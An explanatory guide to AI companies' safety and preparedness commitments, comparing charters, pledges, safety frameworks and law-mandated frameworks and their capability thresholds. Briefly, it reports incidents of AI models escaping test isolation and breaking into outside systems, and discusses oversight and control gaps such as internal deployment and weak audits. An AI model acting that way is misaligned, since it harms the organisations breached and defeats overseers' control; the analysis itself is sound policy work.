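# Safety and preparedness commitments of AI companies: how to read them, test them and judge whether they change decisions

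## What AI companies have promised and in which documents

Safety and preparedness commitments are public promises by AI companies about how they will handle models that could do great harm. A company may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling it, to protect it from theft, or to withhold it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made one of the earliest promises in its 2018 Charter. The latest set, the Dumfries House Principles, came out at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026.

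Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A frontier model from 2023 is therefore unremarkable today. The promises usually address catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death or very large damage. California law, and OpenAI's framework for complying with it, set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. This excludes much of what people reasonably worry about in AI, such as scams, biased hiring and lost jobs, so a company could honour every commitment about catastrophic risk and still cause those harms.

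Some promises, mainly older ones, refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's Charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not cover how dangerous a system is. A model that can do only a few jobs well might still help someone make a pathogen, so newer commitments tend to name specific dangerous abilities.

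### Why companies promise in advance

When companies wrote the first of these documents, no AI system had caused anything like a catastrophe. Safety rules in other industries have often followed accidents, but waiting for an accident is a poor method if the first one could kill thousands of people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma". Because models improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed.

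A promise made in advance is one way to handle the dilemma, because a company can decide what it will do before it knows whether it will have to. Something like this happened in 2025, when several companies released new models with extra safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues, they did so because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

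Companies also have self-interested reasons to make safety commitments. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals, and OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Customers prefer suppliers they can trust. A firm that has promised to police itself can also argue against government regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. These motives don't make a promise worthless, because a company that wanted only to prevent a law may still have written something precise enough for others to hold it to.

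By the time of that accord, one of OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed that the model had got past an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The break-in was well short of a catastrophe, but it showed that a safeguard can be documented and implemented and still fail.

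### The if-then commitment

Much of the newer writing relies on the if-then commitment, a promise to take a specified action if a specified condition is met. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, first proposed what it called responsible scaling policies in 2023. The idea was that a company should keep "scaling", or building larger and more capable models, only as fast as its protections could keep up. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023.

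An invented example shows the parts. Suppose a company called Halden publishes this promise:

> If our model can break into a replica of a power grid's control network without human help, we will not offer it to customers until outside testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to get such an attack past our filters.

The ability to break into the replica is Halden's capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the company must respond. The filters are a safeguard, a measure that lowers risk. Halden could also have trained the model to refuse such requests, watched for suspicious customers, or strengthened security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere).

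If the testers fail for four weeks, Halden has kept its promise and may sell the model. But they might have succeeded in a fifth week, and a patient criminal can keep trying for longer than that. The risk that remains once the safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. Someone at Halden has to judge whether it is small enough, and the promise doesn't specify who should decide or how.

A bigger gap is that the promise covers only customers, so Halden's own engineers may use the model the day it crosses the threshold. Use inside the company, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. A model that can attack a power grid can do so from Halden's own computers if someone there misuses it or if it escapes its controls. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses part of this problem. At Critical, the upper of its two thresholds, it requires safeguards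 during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can agree on the promise. An engineer at Halden who thinks no model will ever get into the replica gives up nothing by signing. The promise becomes hard to keep later, when the company has an impressive new model, competitors close behind it, and an unwelcome test result.

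METR compared twelve company safety policies in December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

### Five kinds of document

A statement about safety can commit a company to a lot or to almost nothing, depending on who wrote the document it appears in, who can change that document, and what happens if the company doesn't do what it said.

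A **charter** is a company's statement of its purpose and lasting principles, usually without tests or deadlines. The company writes it and can replace it. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values and comes close to AGI first. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compares the Charter with a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), in which he promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". That wording assumes they will change. Neither the Charter nor *Our principles* sets a penalty for a breach. The company's staff, its critics and perhaps a court may object to one, but they have to find their own grounds for doing so.

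In a **safety framework**, a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are examples. Company staff write these documents and company leaders approve them. All twelve in METR's comparison include arrangements for updating the policy, so a company can change its promise without breaking it. If it does break the promise, outsiders can compare what it did with a fairly specific text. Where no law backs the framework, the company mainly risks its reputation.

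A **public pledge by one company** is looser still, and may be a blog post, an interview or a remark on stage. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu reported the remark alongside news that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that earlier that month the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Such pledges can influence markets and governments, but they are the easiest kind to drop, because there may be no official text to amend and the speaker can always say that circumstances have changed.

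In a **joint pledge with a government**, several companies sign the same text and a public authority backs it. No company can quietly rewrite the text, though any of them can ignore it. The Biden administration negotiated two rounds of these pledges in 2023. Eight companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined the second round, which The Verge covers in *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty had published one, six had not, and IBM and Samsung had published something narrower or different. At the time, the visible consequence for the six was being listed there as not having published. Some of the six may have published frameworks since.

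President Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding", which fairly describes the whole category. The "super intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The Dumfries House Principles fit here only loosely. King Charles convened the first meeting, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity, then developed the text in talks with participants that Constantin (2026), in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, describes as confidential. The foundation states in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

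The last type of document is the **framework that a law requires**. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The company still chooses its thresholds and can revise them within the limits the law allows, but the legislature decides which subjects the framework must address, and a developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice under the AI Act agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company may have both a voluntary framework and a legally required one, with different thresholds, so it is worth checking which one a spokesperson means.

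### The documents by date

The date in the New Delhi entry comes from Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026), and the information about participants comes from Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

| Date | Document | Who issued or joined it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI | Charter |
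| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Meta, Google, OpenAI and others, with the Biden administration; eight more companies in September | Joint pledge |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Safety framework |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (beta) | OpenAI | Safety framework |
| May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Safety framework |
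| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit; four more later | Joint pledge |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Union | Code under a law |
| September 2025 | Senate Bill 53 | State of California | Law requiring a framework |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Indian and global AI companies, with the Indian government | Joint pledge |
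| 26 April 2026 | *Our principles* | Sam Altman for OpenAI | Charter |
| 12 September 2026 | Statements endorsing slower development | The four biggest AI labs | Company pledges |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with the White House | Joint pledge |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, after talks with companies and others | Joint principles |

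### What an outsider has to ask

To judge what one of these promises is worth, someone outside the company has to answer five questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. **What did the company promise?** This means the exact words, the document they appear in and the version in force on the day. Many well-known promises turn out to name no condition, or no action.
2. **Did anyone test the condition?** A threshold does nothing if nobody checks for it, and a half-hearted test can miss an ability that the model has. Halden could keep its model on sale for years by never building the replica.
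3. **Was the response sufficient?** The company may have added filters, monitoring and better locks, and the residual risk may still be too high. It also matters whether the people who judged it sufficient stood to gain from the release.
4. **Did the company keep the promise or rewrite it?** Revision can be honest, since the first frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist. A change that arrives just as a threshold comes into view deserves a harder look.
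5. **Did the promise change what the company did?** This is the hardest of the five to answer from outside. A company can keep its word to the letter by doing what it would have done anyway, and the evidence that would settle the matter, such as a delayed launch or a cancelled training run, is often known only to its own staff.

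## Reading a charter or public pledge for what it binds

Most public pledges on AI safety run to a sentence or two, and people tend to remember them as firmer than they were. To find out what a company has committed itself to, it helps to take the sentence apart and write down what the company supplied, in its own words, for each of seven parts:

1. who is bound
2. the trigger, meaning the event or finding that brings the duty into force
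3. the action the company must then take
4. the deadline for taking it
5. the evidence that would show an outsider whether the company complied
6. the exceptions
7. who can amend the promise, and whether they have to tell anyone

Halden, the invented company with the power-grid model, does fairly well on this test. It names itself, a trigger (the model breaks into the replica network without human help) and an action (no sales until outside testers have failed for four weeks). But it sets no date for running the replica test. It doesn't promise to publish what the testers find, so if they got past the filters in the second week, the public wouldn't know. It lists no exceptions and doesn't mention amendments, so in practice its managers can change the promise when they like.

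Each blank lets a pledge fail without a visible breach. Some blanks are harmless. A duty that applies all the time needs no trigger, and a company that lists no exceptions may mean there are none. A blank under evidence is nearly always serious, because outsiders then have to rely on the company's own claim that it kept the pledge.

Penalties aren't on the list because a company can make a clear promise that nobody can enforce, and people can at least see when it breaks that promise.

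### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains probably the most drastic promise a leading AI company has made about competition. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would still be giving up the race, but the promise is less self-sacrificing than it sounds, because OpenAI also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone.

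In OpenAI's 2018 charter, "we" meant a nonprofit research laboratory. OpenAI is now a large commercial business under a nonprofit's control, and whether the promise carried over to the business is a separate question.

The trigger requires that the other project share OpenAI's values, take safety seriously and come close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI didn't define any of these conditions. For the third, it said only that a typical case might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which commits it to very little. It also didn't say who would estimate that chance. Presumably OpenAI would, so the people deciding whether to stop competing would be those with the most to lose by stopping.

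Even an honest forecaster would have trouble applying the example, because it can mean two different things. Suppose that four laboratories are level, and that there is an 80% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If the trigger is the chance that a particular rival gets there first, each laboratory has about a 20% chance, and the condition isn't met even though AGI is very likely to be built in that time. If the trigger is the chance that the rival builds AGI within two years, whether or not others do too, each of the four might have a 60% chance. All four would then meet the condition, and if all had adopted OpenAI's Charter, each would have to stop competing and help the others.

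The trigger may already have been met, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as its stated purpose. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the loudest voice for slowing frontier development. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel prizewinners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. That was a forecast of success within two years, from a company that takes safety at least as seriously as OpenAI does. On the looser interpretation, someone who believed Anthropic could have said in 2025 that the condition was met. OpenAI could have replied that Anthropic's forecast was too optimistic, that "powerful AI" was different from AGI, or that OpenAI was just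 as close. OpenAI went on competing, and nobody outside the company can show that this broke the promise.

The charter doesn't specify exactly what OpenAI would do. "Stop competing" might mean ending the training of new models, withdrawing ChatGPT from sale, or only declining to race for the next breakthrough. "Assisting" might mean lending researchers or providing computing power. OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which the other project would have to negotiate. The charter sets no deadline, so OpenAI could put off the duty for as long as the talks lasted. An agreement by one large company to stop competing with another could also break antitrust law, which OpenAI didn't mention and which would act as an unwritten exception.

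OpenAI didn't promise to publish its estimates of how close its rivals were, or to announce that it had considered the question. Outsiders would notice if it stopped and assisted, but if it doesn't, they can't tell whether the trigger hasn't been met, OpenAI never checked, or OpenAI checked and carried on anyway.

A few lines below the promise to stop, OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy for policy and safety would not be enough. A manager who wanted to keep going could cite this principle against the promise.

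### Whether the promise survives

In 2019, when OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, it announced that all investors and employees would sign agreements putting the company's obligation to the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake. At the time, this made the Charter closer to a condition of investing in or working for OpenAI.

OpenAI replaced that structure in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The corporation took on the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the promise to assist a rival is in a separate sentence of the Charter, and a company can keep the mission without the promise.

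Altman's *Our principles* appeared in April 2026. heise online found that it shifted the focus from long-term risk towards present-day politics and economics. Altman opposed concentrating power in a few companies, promised "universal prosperity", and defended OpenAI's spending on data centres as the way to make powerful AI widely available. None of the commitments heise online describes resembles the 2018 Charter's promise to stand aside for a rival. However, the full Charter, including that promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

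There are at least three ways to read this. One is that the promise still binds OpenAI. The company wrote "we commit" and has not publicly withdrawn the words. It also said in 2018 that the Charter would guide it "throughout" the development of AGI, which is still going on. People can reasonably rely on a promise that a company leaves on its website. Altman's promise to explain when and why OpenAI's principles change also supports this reading, because dropping the Charter's boldest commitment would surely need explaining.

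Another interpretation is that the promise has lapsed and the Charter stays online as a historical document. OpenAI has since reorganised, its chief executive has issued a newer statement of principles, and the field is no longer a handful of research laboratories with almost no products. But OpenAI doesn't label the Charter as historical. The introduction is in the present tense, and a visitor would have no reason to think that one paragraph had expired.

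On the most sceptical interpretation, the promise never bound anyone. It was addressed to no one in particular, OpenAI kept every judgement for itself, and the terms were left to later agreements. Courts are generally reluctant to enforce an agreement to agree, and this one had no second party. The state attorneys general who supervise the nonprofit might take an interest in its founding documents, but they would have to decide what "close to AGI" means before they could say that OpenAI had ignored the promise.

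The sceptics are probably right about the law, but the clause remains a public promise until OpenAI withdraws it. OpenAI could settle the question in one sentence. Until it does, it is safest to treat the clause as a statement of what OpenAI believed in 2018 and not to use it to predict what the company will do.

### The superalignment computing pledge

Including a number makes a promise look precise. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

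This pledge seems to specify who is bound, what they must do and by when. But OpenAI pledged a fraction of its compute without publishing the total or a way of counting it. "Secured" might cover only the chips it was already running, or also chips it had ordered and cloud capacity it had reserved for later years. "To date" limits the total to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while many people took the promise to mean a fifth of whatever OpenAI had at any time.

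Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, and that its annual use grew from 100 units in the first year of the pledge to 1,000 in the fourth. A pledge of 20% of the 2023 total would come to 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over the four years. In the fourth year, that would be 0.5% of what the company used. A pledge of 20% of current use would come to 200 units that year, forty times as much.

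Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised computing power, that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its total never came near 20%. According to Fortune's sources, the team never learned how the company meant to calculate the figure, or whether most of the computing power might arrive in the final year.

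Altman replied in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI also told US senators who had asked about the pledge that it was never meant for one team alone. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said in it that it expected many teams to contribute. But "safety efforts" is a much wider category than the control of superhuman AI. It could include ChatGPT's filters, which OpenAI would need anyway to sell the product.

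So Fortune's sources and OpenAI could both be right. The team may have received a small fraction of the computing power it expected while the company as a whole used a fifth of some total on safety. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing its July 2023 computing total, the amount it has used on safety since, and a list of the work it counts. The four years run until July 2027, so even on the strictest reading the company could still claim to be on schedule. The people who lost their chips in 2024 could not hold the company to an annual share because it had not promised one.

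### The White House Joint Commitment

Reports use two names for the agreement that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Deutscher and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly the same text, because the date, signatories and four layers of controls match, and Deutscher and Free Press Journal quote the same sentence about each company's responsibility for developing its technology safely.

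December's list of the six signatories includes SpaceX instead of xAI, which shows why it is useful to check which legal entity owns the models. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

No trigger is necessary, because the duties apply throughout training and deployment. The action has four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems
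- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

That is much more definite than the Charter. Its weakness is that the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company's monitoring looks only for crude attempts to make a nerve agent, and reliably catches them, an auditor could truthfully report that everything works. None of the four layers requires a company to delay or withhold a model, either. The company has to fix problems, but it could do so while the model is already on sale.

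The clause on hacking responds to real incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from test environments, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The clause also shows why exact wording matters. Free Press Journal quotes the companies as promising controls to ensure that models don't access systems in "unintended ways", but Duball's report has "intended", which reverses the meaning and seems to be an error.

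Deutscher describes the layers as recommendations, several of which the six companies already followed. For those, the signatories promised to continue their existing practices.

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on a set of deadlines, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

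This is an improvement because a missed deadline is easy to see. In January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a company that can't has missed it. But the deadline covers only hiring and, as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December date with a signed contract and an audit planned for 2028. The commitment on the board meeting is weaker still, since a company that aims to hold one and doesn't has arguably done what it said.

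The commitments still mostly leave open what evidence outsiders will get. A roadmap has to be announced, so outsiders will see it. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the companies haven't committed to publishing them or giving them to the government, so outsiders may never learn what the auditor concluded, even if they know who it is.

Reporters disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan says the pledges are still voluntary. Semafor, the news site that first reported the dates, calls the accord nonbinding in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). "Voluntary" is the better description, since Duball found no enforcement mechanism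 in September and the December announcement didn't add one.

The process for amending the document is informal so far. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the document "a start", and the December dates came out of one such meeting. The same people could presumably move those dates at the next one. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they could not change a law themselves.

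### The Dumfries House Principles

It is hard to tell which companies, if any, signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which published the text, names companies whose people helped develop it, but its announcement does not list any signatories. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said "we welcome" the principles, which does not establish that OpenAI signed them. A company accused of ignoring the principles could say that it only attended the talks.

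The ten principles are mostly statements of value. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives two of them as "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable". Companies are unlikely to disagree publicly with such statements, and no finding about a model would oblige anyone to become more prudent under them.

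The detail under the headings is better. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications", and that one of these would let people appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education and security. That is close to a usable promise, because an outsider could check whether patients have such an appeal when a hospital uses AI. It would still be unclear whether the company that built the model or the hospital that used it had to provide the appeal.

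Thesis9 argues that the principles give journalists and campaigners something to quote if a company later removes every route to a human appeal. This is fair, and it may be most of what the drafters wanted, since Ditchley describes the aim as setting out values and limits that people can use to judge their choices. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who welcomed the principles, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies can't go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The principles don't stop them from doing so. They set no deadline, no one checks compliance, and they state no procedure for revising the text, although the King said it could never be the final word.

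In the table, "blank" means that the people who made the pledge supplied nothing definite for that part.

| Part | Stop-and-assist clause | Superalignment pledge | Joint Commitment | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | OpenAI as it was in 2018 | OpenAI | Six companies | Blank |
| Trigger | An example only | Not needed | Not needed | Blank |
| Action | Stop and assist, terms to follow | 20% of an unpublished total | Four layers of controls and audits | Mostly blank |
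| Deadline | Blank | July 2027 | Blank until December 2026; none for finishing audits | Blank |
| Evidence | Blank | Blank | Public roadmap; otherwise blank | Blank |
| Exceptions | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Who can amend | Blank | Blank | Blank | Blank |

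## What the safety frameworks require at each threshold

Safety frameworks leave fewer blanks than charters and pledges, because a company that writes one usually has to name a danger and say what it will do about it. The binding part is often a single table in the middle of twenty pages of explanation. Each line of such a table can be reduced to four entries:

1. the risk category, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks
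2. the capability threshold within it
3. the response the company owes once a model crosses the threshold
4. the stage at which it owes that response, which may be training, internal use or release

It also helps to copy the exact verb, because companies use "require", "recommend", "expect" and "aim" within a few pages of one another, and only "require" commits them to much.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities. A model crosses the lower one, High, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, meaning help they could not have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls in place while it develops the model, but safeguards against misuse are due only "before external deployment", so its staff can use the model before those safeguards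 are ready.

Thresholds also depend on the size of the harm, which companies tend to specify in a footnote. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher threshold, at harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm without giving a figure for either.

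### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published version 2 of its framework on 15 April 2025. Under it, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Three categories meet all five criteria, and the table summarizes their thresholds. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw.

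| Category | High threshold | What OpenAI's table requires at High | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
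| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls; misuse safeguards for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
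| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI's requirements for a High rating differ by risk category. Cybersecurity is the only category in which the rating brings a specific duty covering OpenAI's internal use of the model. For self-improvement, the table lists only security controls, although OpenAI also has a general rule that any High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment.

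At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" in all three categories until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For biological and chemical risks, it also promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness.

The instruction to halt development is the strongest in the framework, but it has gaps. The halt ends once OpenAI has *specified* the Critical standards, which only requires writing them down. After that, only the requirement for safeguards during development still applies. OpenAI also doesn't say which models the halt covers. It could stop work on only the model that crossed the threshold, or stop the training of any model as capable.

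Version 2 sets no standards for Critical models. Its appendix covers only High models, listing example safeguards and the security practices OpenAI requires for them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so it probably saw the halt as a fallback in case the update came late. In August 2026, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Two weeks later, it rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

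OpenAI calls its second test for self-improvement a "lagging indicator", because research must run at five times its 2024 speed for several months before the test is met. A halt at that point would come after the acceleration it was supposed to prevent. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but only if OpenAI recognised such an agent.

Dangers that fail the five criteria get weaker treatment. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication (a model surviving and spreading by itself) and three other subjects into "research categories", for which it lists only potential responses. One potential response is a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model rated High or above. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework and handles it through usage rules. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for manipulation, so the same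 model could trigger a response there but not at OpenAI.

### Google DeepMind's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind lists version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the latest version of its framework. The main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing about it. There are five:

- helping people with low to medium resources to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
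- helping with high-impact cyberattacks
- manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, a level that the company calls exploratory
- substantially accelerating AI progress compared with historical rates
- fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added two tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons attacks on that smaller scale. The other covers a model that understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out it "significantly undermining human control". The framework also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level.

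Google DeepMind defines most of its misuse thresholds by consequences. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes capabilities, so a tester can at least check whether a model found and exploited a zero-day. To apply Google DeepMind's threshold, someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but two honest analysts could easily disagree about whether the same test results met the threshold.

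The company considers the risk from a model at a critical level for misuse acceptable if safeguards have reduced the danger to an acceptable level and the model's weights are secure enough. The safeguards condition is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For models that speed up AI research, it also covers high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems. So during training, only the security condition applies.

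Google DeepMind's security condition is loose. The company recommends a security level for each critical level, using a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. For the three misuse levels it recommends "2+", which is meant to hold off insiders and well-resourced criminals but not the most capable states. It recommends level 3 for accelerating AI research and level 4 for automating it. However, the company can accept a model that falls short if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", or if it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It also says the whole industry has to take on level 4.

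In December 2025, METR counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Version 3.1 of its framework only implies a halt, which would follow if the company found the risk unacceptable and kept to its own conditions. The framework has no instruction to stop as direct as OpenAI's. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and the stronger security level, but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

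### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and what replaced them

Anthropic's original policy was the closest of the three to a simple ladder, with stricter rules at each level. Anthropic modeled it on biosafety levels, which set how carefully laboratories must handle a microbe. Version 1.0, from September 2023, placed the models then on sale at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and assigned ASL-3 to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse.

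From version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic separated the danger from the response. Reaching certain capability thresholds meant upgrading to the ASL-3 standard for deployment, for security, or for both. Planned deployment measures, which Anthropic (2026) lists in its history of the policy, included filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and checks on who gets fuller access. For security, it planned to require several people's approval for access to the weights. By version 2.1 there were four main thresholds:

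- helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- substantially helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes
- fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher
- dramatically accelerating the growth of AI capabilities

If a model could automate entry-level research, Anthropic would also have had to make a written case identifying the main risks from misalignment and explaining how it had dealt with them. A level's requirements could depend on footnotes. In May 2025, version 2.2 of its framework changed one so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

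In version 1.0, Anthropic promised that if it couldn't meet the standard a model called for, it would pause training or delay release until it could. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 first let managers approve quicker measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those weren't available, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the failure was in security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. The pause would end only when the protections were working, whereas OpenAI's halt could end once a standard for them was written.

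Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds instead of a ladder of AI Safety Levels, though Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" as the name for a package of protections. For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

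| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
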